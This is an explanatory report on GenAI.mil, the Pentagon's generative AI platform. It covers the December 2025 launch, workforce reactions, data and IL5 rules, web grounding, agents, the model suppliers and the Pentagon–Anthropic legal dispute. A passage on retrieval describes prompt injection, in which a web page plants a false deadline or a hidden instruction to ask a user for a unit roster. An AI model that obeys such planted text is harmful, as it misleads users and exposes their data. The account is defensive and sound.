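# GenAI.mil: the Pentagon's generative AI platform and its launch in December 2025

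## How GenAI.mil came about and how it was launched

GenAI.mil is a US Department of Defense (Pentagon) website that provides commercial generative AI, which is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to a written request. Roughly three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use it, but only for unclassified work. Google Cloud (2025) gave examples such as summarizing policy handbooks and pulling the key terms out of a statement of work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched the site on 9 December 2025. Its first product was Google Cloud's Gemini for Government, and versions of ChatGPT and Grok became available there in August 2026.

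To access GenAI.mil, users need a common access card, the department's standard smart-card ID, and a computer on its nonclassified network, according to the Pentagon news service article *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). They may enter controlled unclassified information (CUI), unclassified government information that law or policy requires agencies to protect. The site's Impact Level 5 (IL5) authorization, the Pentagon's security approval for cloud services that hold its more sensitive unclassified data, permits this. Neither the CUI designation nor the IL5 authorization ensures that answers are accurate, and generative models do produce hallucinations, false statements presented as fact.

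### Task Force Lima and the services' own chatbots

By then, the Pentagon had been experimenting with the technology for more than two years. In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for getting the department to adopt data and AI tools. Hicks wanted interim guidance on risks and good practice within 45 days, according to the military technology news site DefenseScoop.

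The task force found many possible uses, both in offices and in operations. It also warned, in CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), that hallucinations, security vulnerabilities and a shortage of good testing methods limited where the department could sensibly use the tools. Users, it said, should understand those limits before relying on a model for anything critical to safety or security. Its recommendations included user education, "plain-language guidance" and trial projects before any department-wide rollout. It wanted the department to rely on commercial products where they were good enough. In the meantime, it wanted the department to expand two in-house chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, faster so that employees would stop typing government information into public ones.

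The largest predecessor to GenAI.mil was NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in June 2024 and named after NIPRNet, the Pentagon's nonclassified network. The laboratory built it from customized versions of publicly available models, which the Air Force never identified, though they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that more than 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) used it in the first three months, and that 700,000 people from across the Pentagon used it in all. The Army blocked it from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money on building what it could buy.

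The Army had CamoGPT, which its AI Integration Center began prototyping in 2024. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) says the tool draws on Army doctrine and training materials and handles CUI and some classified information. Users could upload document collections for the model to consult and share sets of prompts and files with colleagues, according to the Tradewind AI product listing. In September 2024, the Army also brought a commercial product, Ask Sage, into its cloud, starting with 400 accounts (DefenseScoop, 2024). Ask Sage later powered a larger service, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which the Army introduced in May 2025 in an article it had the new platform write (U.S. Army, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, 2025).

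By mid-2025 the department had several overlapping chatbots, and one service was blocking another's. A single platform for everyone was a fairly obvious next step. The team behind it came out of Task Force Lima. When the Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024, it set up an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to carry out the task force's recommendations, Federal News Network reported in *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. In its launch announcement, the department credited that cell with driving GenAI.mil.

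### Contracts, a White House plan and a reorganization

In June 2025 the CDAO gave OpenAI a $200 million agreement for prototypes, with the work due to end in July 2026, DefenseScoop reported. On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced matching awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The $200 million is a ceiling for each contract, and the total reaches $800 million only if the CDAO exercises every option, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). The stated purpose was for the four companies to help the CDAO develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out steps by itself, a more ambitious goal than an office chatbot.

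That same month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which says the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its ..." to stay militarily preeminent (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Pentagon officials have cited the plan as their mandate ever since, and they presented GenAI.mil as fulfilling it.

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the CDAO's predecessor, thought the message to the force was "loud and clear: This isn't a priority." Supporters responded that the move would put research, engineering and deployment in one organization and get products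 to users faster. On GenAI.mil, at least, the supporters seem closer to right, since less than four months later Michael's organization gave nearly the whole workforce access to an AI tool, which the defense secretary personally promoted. However, speed was not the only concern about the move, and the complaints in December were about speed.

### 9 December 2025

Some employees learned of GenAI.mil a day before the launch. In the first version of the Pentagon News story, dated 9 December, Lopez wrote that several people at the Pentagon had received a pop-up on their computers "yesterday". Others saw it when they logged in on the 9th. It showed a stylized GenAI.mil logo, a line about victory belonging to those who embrace innovation, a link, and the words "I want YOU to use AI". Security training generally teaches people not to click links in unannounced pop-ups, and some employees were suspicious.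 DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports that, according to a senior Army official, colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. Lopez wrote that others suspected a cybersecurity test.

The official explanations arrived on the 9th. Michael unveiled the platform in a conference speech, promising AI on three million desktops by the end of the week, and sorted its uses into organizational, intelligence and warfighting activities. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025), which covered the speech, noted that details about implementation were sparse. Michael also said that the department had had "very little to show" for the previous five years of AI. That seems hard on NIPRGPT and its 700,000 users. (Michael later put the number of AI users in the department that December at 80,000. Perhaps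 he was counting regular users, since the Air Force's figure takes in everyone who used NIPRGPT during its development and pilot phase.)

In a video posted on X, Hegseth said, "The future of American warfare is here, and it's spelled AI," and added that the software would help the military analyze video and imagery quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) reported. That pitch differed from the product Google described in its announcement the same day, which was a tool for unclassified work and focused on onboarding paperwork, compliance checklists and contracting.

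Hegseth introduced the platform to all personnel in a short memo, *Harness Artificial Intelligence Now with GenAI* (2025), which explained how to reach it and stated that it was authorized for CUI. He wrote that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" and wanted AI to be part of their "battle rhythm every single day." Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, read this as an instruction, and it is hard to read it otherwise.

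Hegseth's memo told people to use the tool but did not make clear exactly what they had to do. He listed things Gemini can help with (writing documents, answering questions, research, formatting) but did not name any task that should stay off the platform. He set no measure of compliance and no penalty for ignoring the instruction. He did not mention that the tool makes mistakes, or say who is responsible for a mistake that ends up in an official document. He also did not mention training, beyond telling people to learn the tool. The site itself provided some of the missing guidance, with a green banner about what users may share and a reminder to double-check every answer.

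A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that the order was a department-level mandate, whereas earlier AI programs had felt optional. But a senior enlisted leader in an Air Force line unit told the outlet, "I don't feel forced to use it," and had decided not to use GenAI.mil until someone explained which workflows it was for.

### How the workforce took it

Most of what is known about the first reactions comes from DefenseScoop's interviews with current and former defense personnel, from junior service members to senior officials, in the week or so after the launch. Most spoke anonymously because they had no permission to talk to the press. The interviews are good evidence of what people were worried or pleased about, but not of how many felt either way.

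Users mostly praised the site for helping with routine writing, such as award packages, emails, performance reviews and orders. The Army official who spoke of a mandate thought Gemini's answers read more naturally than those of other models and called it "one of the better, if not the best, model we've received so far." An infantry corporal had written entire standard operating procedures with the platform and said it had covered things he hadn't thought of. He expected it to be a "net positive", but warned that everything it produces needs proofreading and fact-checking. A reservist who tried it on 60-day training plans was less impressed. He found the plans fine, but said they lacked the proper doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop", meaning generic filler. He still expected the platform to save him time eventually.

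The angriest comments came from people who already knew the older tools. "People are furious that it brings less capability than NIPRGPT," one defense official said. Another official familiar with the department's earlier efforts saw GenAI.mil as a set of separate commercial products that would lock the Pentagon in. The first official did not name the missing features, so the complaint is hard to check fully, but some evidence supports it. NIPRGPT reportedly offered models from more than one company, while GenAI.mil started with only Gemini. The Air Force also conceded in a memo to its staff that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need".

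That memo also announced that NIPRGPT would close on 31 December, months ahead of plan. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that users had three weeks to move their work and no export tool. Their chats and workspaces would disappear, and their uploaded files would not transfer automatically. Some of the fury was probably as much about the abrupt closure as about Gemini. Army users had an easier time because the Army kept both CamoGPT, as a research platform, and its Ask Sage workspace. By early February 2026, every military branch except the Coast Guard had nonetheless adopted GenAI.mil as its main platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

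Newer users instead worried about privacy, about answers built on web pages, and about which tasks they shouldn't use the tool for. They asked whether a soldier should use it for the risk assessment worksheet that precedes a day at the rifle range, or for a weather analysis before a drone flight. They also asked who would be to blame if it inserted an error, nobody caught it and someone got hurt. Google had listed "detailed risk assessments for operational planning" among the product's uses in its launch announcement.

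### The argument about training

Most of the interviewees were unsure how far to trust the platform, and several complained that nobody had taught them to use it. DefenseScoop's sources said that the Pentagon had issued no comprehensive guide and no formal training for the platform, only a ban on uploading personal data. One official put it more strongly: "no training whatsoever". Yet on launch day the department had announced, in Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), that it was providing free training to all employees. ("Department of War" is a secondary name that the department has used since a September 2025 executive order.)

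Both sides were partly right. Lopez's launch story gave the address of an online training page on GenAI.mil, so some training apparently existed from the start, but people who first met the tool through a pop-up could easily have missed it. Some units ran their own training, including a Marine Corps force that on 12 December held a course for commanders on writing prompts, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. By March 2026 Google was running regular training sessions and office hours with the CDAO, according to *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). An event that month offered getting-started videos and advance registration for a course on building agents, which on GenAI.mil are usually chatbots that a user sets up for a repeated task.

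There were too few training places to meet demand. Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents* reported in March that 26,000 people had completed training since December and that future sessions were fully booked. The platform had 1.2 million users by then, so about one in fifty had finished a course. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported Michael's remarks in June that 50,000 had signed up, that there was still a waiting list, and that the policies were now "written out clearly". He took the demand as a sign of enthusiasm, which it surely was, but it was also a sign that the department had told everyone to start immediately when it had room to teach only a small fraction of them. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* reported that breakout rooms filled past capacity when Tinker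 Air Force Base in Oklahoma held a workshop built around GenAI.mil in August.

The other half of the complaint was about what everyone should know before using the tool, and more seats would not have settled it. In the National Guard, training was left to the individual states, according to NGAUS, the Guard's association. On 7 December 2026, two days before the platform's first anniversary, Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was still working on requirements that a top training official described as "very basic".

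## What the platform does with users' data and questions

Suppose a sergeant has to write a one-page guide for the unit on claiming travel expenses. The sergeant inserts a common access card into a government computer on the nonclassified network, opens GenAI.mil and picks a model. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defense official said they liked Gemini for search and ChatGPT for "text-based work". Marines can't use a personal laptop, because the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a service-wide message, authorizes the site only on government-furnished equipment. Under a green banner about what users may share, the sergeant types a question and can attach a PDF, a Word document or a plain text file.

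On its own, a model writes from patterns it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also gives it passages from a set of documents. Software splits the documents into short passages and compares each one with the user's question, usually by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It adds the closest matches to the model's input along with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. Web grounding works the same way, but with passages from web search results. GenAI.mil's version may differ in detail from this usual process. Neither method changes the model, so uploading a regulation helps it answer the current question without training it on the regulation.

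The sergeant receives an answer, reportedly with citation markers beside the retrieved material, and a reminder to double-check it. At launch, Lopez asked the tool how it would help the department, and its answer included processing satellite images and auditing computer code. Lopez then wrote that Hegseth himself had "provided that validation" and quoted the memo in which Hegseth praised the tool, though this endorsement was not a check of the tool's answer.

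### What users may enter

The guide needs no personal data, but the travel claims behind it contain a lot, and the rules on personal data have changed. In January 2026 the Marine Corps message allowed controlled unclassified information but barred personally identifiable information, protected health information and anything classified. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reported at the end of August that the Navy's guidance also barred both kinds of personal data.

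Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, describes a much looser rule, based on an authorization received on 29 November 2026. Users may now enter 36 categories of personal information, including Social Security numbers, passport details, biometrics and information about children. Classified material is still prohibited. The permitted categories include "medical information", but the guide tells Marines not to enter medical records or healthcare data. It is not obvious whether they may enter a note saying that a corporal can't run because of a bad knee.

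In July, the Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026) required a privacy impact assessment and approval for each specific use of personal or health information, regardless of the platform's accreditation. The Semper Admin guide cites that message for other purposes but omits this requirement. It says that the November authorization replaces the January message on data types, but does not say whether it affects the July message. A careful Marine would probably conclude that the platform can now hold Social Security numbers but that a particular project still needs approval to enter them.

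### What IL5 covers

The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide for companies selling cloud services to the Pentagon, sets the requirements for Impact Level 5 (IL5). IL5 is for unclassified national security systems and for controlled unclassified information (CUI) that needs more protection than the level below provides. Data held off military premises must stay in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or outlying US areas unless an authorizing official permits otherwise, and the company must list every place where the data might be. These rules are partly meant to keep foreign governments from seizing the data.

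Only clouds that serve the Pentagon or the federal government qualify. DISA allows the Pentagon's data to share hardware with another federal agency's if software separates the two. Assessors also look at who manages and monitors the service, mainly to see whether those employees meet the rules on "U.S. persons".

Approval has two steps. DISA assesses a particular product, rather than the company behind it, and gives it a provisional authorization. An official on the customer's side then accepts the remaining risk of putting the department's information there. IL5 approval therefore means officials have judged the risk tolerable, and DISA states in its guide that following its rules does not guarantee complete security.

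Assessors for Impact Level 5 (IL5) examine networks, locations, staff and access controls, but they do not test whether Gemini states the travel rules correctly. IL5 authorization also does not prevent users from pasting in a Secret document, even though the system is not approved to hold Secret material, which requires Impact Level 6.

### Who sees the prompts, and other open questions

Despite the IL5 label, users told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that they worried about where their questions went, who could see them and whether the companies would train on them. The Pentagon office in charge of GenAI.mil did not answer the outlet's detailed questions before publication. The site's FAQ and terms of use may include more detail, but only people with access to the platform can open them.

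The public statements are clearest on whether users' data trains AI models. Google Cloud says that the department's data "is never used to train Google's public models". OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) says that the data stays isolated in the government environment and does not train or improve the company's "public or commercial models". A defense official likewise told Nextgov that engineers had built the military ChatGPT to be separate from the commercial one. These are fairly strong assurances that a soldier's prompt won't resurface in the public chatbot, but the two companies' promises don't cover a model that only the government uses. Nothing suggests that either company is training such a model on users' prompts, and the department might reasonably want one, but the companies could make their statements cover this case too.

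The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of who can read users' prompts, but users should assume that the department can. The Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* says that the service will monitor the use of such tools under its policies for government information systems. On a military health site, the Department of Defense's *Warning Notice and Consent to Monitor* tells users that security measures are there to protect the government's interests, "not for your personal benefit or privacy", though it exempts privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy from investigative searches. A U.S. Air Force user agreement for another site applies its monitoring terms whether or not a banner appears. Neither the notice nor the agreement is about GenAI.mil, but the department's ordinary monitoring rules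 probably apply there too.

OpenAI's promise of isolation covers where data goes but does not specify which of its engineers, if any, can see it. DISA warns that weaknesses in shared clouds could let a provider's privileged users access customers' data, which is one reason it wants assessors to review those employees. Members of the public might also see some prompts. In an August memo that predates GenAI.mil, the U.S. Army (2025) noted that prompts and AI-generated content can qualify as government records, which people may request under the Freedom of Information Act.

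It is also unclear how long the platform keeps prompts. Chat histories persist so users can return to old conversations, but no public source seems to give a retention period or say whether deleting a chat removes every copy. Under the Army memo, system owners were to capture and store prompts and outputs as potential records, then apply the usual retention schedules. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ*, a public page about its older chatbot, said that the system logged and audited all interactions and that uploads were private unless the user shared them. Publishing a similar page about GenAI.mil would take little effort and would answer several of these questions.

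Accidental disclosure is the risk users can do most about. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company EdgeRunner AI sells AI systems to the military, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much context to get a better answer, including planning details, internal emails and tactics. The published safeguards are mostly rules for users to follow. Semper Admin tells Marines to check material before entering it, to leave it out when in doubt, and to expect administrative or disciplinary action if they submit health records or classified information. Neither the Pentagon's launch announcement nor the suppliers' announcements mention software that would detect prohibited material when a user pastes it in.

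Permitted files can reveal sensitive information when combined. One unclassified file might give the dates when a unit has cancelled leave, another its fuel order and a third a port booking. Together they could reveal a deployment. Staff have always had to watch for this, but a chatbot makes it easier to combine and summarize such files, and a saved history keeps them together afterwards. The launch announcements from the Pentagon and Google do not address the problem, and neither does OpenAI's announcement.

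Retrieval also lets outsiders' text into the conversation. Someone could plant a false deadline on a web page that the sergeant's search finds, or hide an instruction there, such as one to ask the user for a list of everyone in the unit. The model receives the page and the sergeant's question as one body of text and may follow the planted line as if the sergeant had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI says it has built safeguards into both the model and the platform. A former defense official told Nextgov that the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get into the environment or the model might get out of it. Both efforts are relevant to prompt injection, but without published results it is hard to know how well GenAI.mil resists it.

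### Does grounding make the answers more reliable?

In its launch announcement, the Department of War wrote that grounding Gemini in Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". But a defense official who knew the older military chatbots told DefenseScoop that Google's product seemed to draw by default on cached web pages. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context", even if Google had probably picked the more authoritative sources. The earlier tools used collections of documents that units had selected themselves.

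The sergeant's travel guide shows how both can be right. The Pentagon is right in a case where, for example, the deadline for filing a claim changed last month. Without retrieval, a model trained before the change may give the old deadline, or invent a paragraph number to go with it. With web grounding, the search finds the current regulation on an official site, the model reports the new deadline, and the sergeant can confirm it in a minute by following the citation.

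Suppose instead that the search finds an outdated copy of the regulation on a base's website. The model gives the old deadline and cites that copy accurately, which makes the answer look as if somebody has checked it. Or the unit's commander may have set an earlier deadline in a letter that isn't on the web. In both cases the sergeant would do better to switch off the web sources and upload the current regulation and the commander's letter, which is close to what the official recommends. Even then, the model could misread a table or skip an exception.

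Web grounding removes one cause of error and adds another, and which matters more depends on the task. The phrase "in any context" goes too far, because a search is usually better than a model's memory for recent public information. Turning off web access also doesn't limit the user to vetted material, since the model still relies on its training data, which Saltsman called "a black box" for most commercial systems. The Pentagon's "dramatically" is also unsupported, because the announcement gave no error rates with or without grounding. Google told DefenseScoop that the platform uses RAG and linked to a document about how it curates the index, but did not answer the outlet's specific questions.

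The official's best point was that web sources were on by default, and the average user wouldn't know to look for the setting that turned them off or understand why it mattered. Searching the web by default is sensible for everyday questions, but users whose work requires every source to be verifiable need to know they can turn it off.

### The boat-strike answer

The best-known answer from GenAI.mil appeared on Reddit almost as soon as the site opened. Someone who apparently had access described a hypothetical in which they were a commander who had ordered a missile strike on a boat suspected of carrying drugs, then a second strike to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. They asked whether any of this violated department policy. The scenario closely matched a recent US strike that was already publicly disputed. In the screenshot, the chatbot replied that several of the actions would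 be clear violations of policy and the laws of armed conflict. It called the order to kill the survivors "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey".

Straight Arrow News, a US news outlet, found the post and broke the story. According to Wilkins, in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI*, the outlet then contacted a military source with access to the chatbot, who reported getting a similar answer that described the second strike as illegal. This makes the screenshot much more believable, though it doesn't prove that it was genuine. It also suggests that the answer wasn't a one-off, which was a possibility because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The Marine Corps message refers to this variation when it calls these tools "non-deterministic".

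The episode shows that at launch Gemini would answer a pointed question about the law of war, and that nobody had set it up to avoid a subject embarrassing to the defense secretary. Its answer is weak evidence about the real strike, because the prompt supplied facts that investigators would have to establish, including that the men were survivors and that the commander meant to kill them. The source of the answer is also unclear. The model may have drawn on military manuals in its training data or on web pages that its search retrieved, and by then many articles online called the strike illegal. A lawyer would want to see the passage of law behind the conclusion, which a screenshot doesn't provide.

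Google built the model, and agreeing with the law in one case doesn't show that it follows the law reliably. Wilkins therefore gave the chatbot too much credit in seeing it as a machine that the military had built to follow the military's rules meticulously. The chatbot's answer may well have been correct, but as a legal opinion it was no better than an answer calling the strike lawful would have been.

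### Agent Designer and its limits

On 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets people without programming skills build an AI agent by describing in ordinary language what it should do. This saves them from retyping the same instructions for recurring tasks. Kelly suggested agents that draft pre-meeting papers, pull action items from team calls, write award submissions or break a large project into a checklist with dates. The sergeant could upload the travel regulation once, write instructions for answering questions about it, and let the rest of the unit use the agent.

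In *Improved but incomplete*, a May opinion piece in DefenseScoop, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, described building an agent on GenAI.mil that wrote a brief on personnel recovery news every morning. The agent could not email the brief to his team, or even to him. It could use public sources and uploaded files but could not access email or SharePoint, the Microsoft system where many offices keep their documents. To share an agent, he had to add colleagues one at a time, and they had to know which menu to look in. If a task exceeded the amount of text the model can handle at once, he had to prompt the agent to continue. He concluded that the tool was a customizable chatbot builder and not yet a true agent, which seems fair.

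He found similar gaps elsewhere on the platform. Users could reopen old chats, but the model couldn't draw on them in a new one, so it couldn't retain their preferred formats. Schaeffer thought this might be for security. The model could analyze survey results in a PDF but couldn't produce a spreadsheet file, so users had to copy the text and build the table by hand. Its document-making tool regularly failed. Google had also added an API for connecting other software, but some users had frequent connection failures.

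The agents' lack of a connection to email is inconvenient, but it offers some protection. If a planted instruction takes over an agent that can't send messages, the agent can't email the unit's files to an outsider. Connecting agents to mailboxes and SharePoint would make them far more useful, but it would also make prompt injection more dangerous.

There is no public sign that the Pentagon or Google has lifted these limits. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the ChatGPT version that arrived on 31 August offers files, projects and custom GPTs, which are reusable chatbots for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms. That gives the sergeant a second way to build the travel assistant. The Pentagon said only that more features would follow, and did not promise access to email or SharePoint. Semper Admin still lists agent-building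 and API access as future features, but its list comes from the January message, and both had arrived by May.

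## Which companies' models are on the platform

Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil until 31 August 2026, when ChatGPT and Grok became available. Anthropic's Claude is still not on the platform, although officials said in December 2025 that it would soon follow Gemini, as Vincent noted when ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a checklist for suppliers. Judging by the four companies' experience, a model needs a contract, terms of use that both sides accept, a version built for government and an IL5 authorization before the CDAO can release it. These don't have to come in that order. Claude had its IL5 authorization in June 2025, a month before Anthropic's Pentagon contract, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits.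 The Pentagon was also already using a government version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Of the four requirements, Anthropic lacked only an agreement on terms. OpenAI didn't begin work on a version for CUI until February 2026.

| Company | Contract | Terms for GenAI.mil | IL5 authorization | On the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2025 | Not public | By December 2025 | 9 December 2025 |
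| OpenAI | June 2025 | "All lawful uses" | By August 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | July 2025 | Not public | By August 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Refused "all lawful uses" | June 2025 | No |

### ChatGPT and Grok

Both additions were late. On 22 December 2025, the Pentagon announced its agreement to add Grok (Chu, 2025, *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations*). The target was early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Nobody appears to have explained publicly why adding Grok took until the end of August.

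OpenAI announced its deal on 9 February 2026. In June it expected to launch in "early July", according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026), but it missed that date by about eight weeks. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Defense One, 2026) attributes the wait to months of security testing. The testing explains why the work took from February to the summer, but it doesn't really explain the missed July date, since OpenAI presumably knew about the testing when it gave that date.

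OpenAI's military product is called ChatGPT Mil, and the Department of War recommends it for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Grok for Government has three reasoning modes (Auto, Fast and Expert), customizable workspaces, and "playbooks" that save a way of doing a task for others to reuse. The department suggested it for market research by contracting staff and for managing supply chains. In December, the department also promised "real-time global insights" from X, Elon Musk's social network. X is not among the features it listed in August, so it is unclear whether users ever got this. Users may be better off without it, because posts on X could contain prompt injections.

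Sources use different names for the company behind Grok. Musk's AI company, xAI, developed Grok and won the 2025 contract, then became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls the business SpaceXAI. The Pentagon calls the product "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government satellite services, so Starshield AI is probably the same business under a name for government customers. *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (Washington Examiner, 2026) says the 2025 contract was with Starshield AI, but the CDAO announced it as an award to xAI.

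### Why Claude is missing

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when they started discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of the CDAO. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law "was not written to address" some of what AI makes possible, so the company might not want to take part in some uses even if they were lawful. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

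The Pentagon argued that it, rather than its suppliers, should decide how it used their models. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably object to that. Michael was troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

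Up to this point, either side could have walked away from the failed contract negotiation. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk (a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems) or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military can't do without it.

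Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on revised contract language.

### The court rulings

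Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. But Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

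The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 decision. The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", and that the next supplier would now have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

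The main question is whether future versions of Claude pose a special risk. Every supplier trains new versions, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon argues that Anthropic is more likely to build limits into a later version because it was the only supplier that had insisted on them. That is a fair reason to buy from another supplier, but the judges disagreed about whether it also makes a company a national security risk.

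The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and the label under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and there is no public sign of a settlement. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

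Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not by itself put Claude on GenAI.mil. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, so it and Anthropic would still have to agree on terms.

### What the other companies accepted

Of the three companies on the platform, only OpenAI seems to have described its GenAI.mil terms publicly, and only briefly. It wrote in February that the safeguards in its models support "all lawful uses", and listed no exceptions. A spokesperson told Axios that classified work would need "a new or modified agreement" (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). OpenAI announced a further Pentagon deal around 27 February, just as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

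Google declined to comment to Axios. Its later contract for classified work mentions both of Anthropic's concerns, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, a special operations association. The parties to the contract agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". This is weaker than what Anthropic wanted, because "should not" is softer than a ban and the clause permits these uses with oversight, without defining how much is appropriate. There is no public evidence that the same wording covers Gemini on GenAI.mil.

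xAI did not respond to Axios and seems to have published nothing about its terms. In May SpaceX, Google and OpenAI were among eight companies that agreed to "lawful operational use" of their products on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Hegseth had also ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use". Google and xAI have therefore probably accepted that language for GenAI.mil too.

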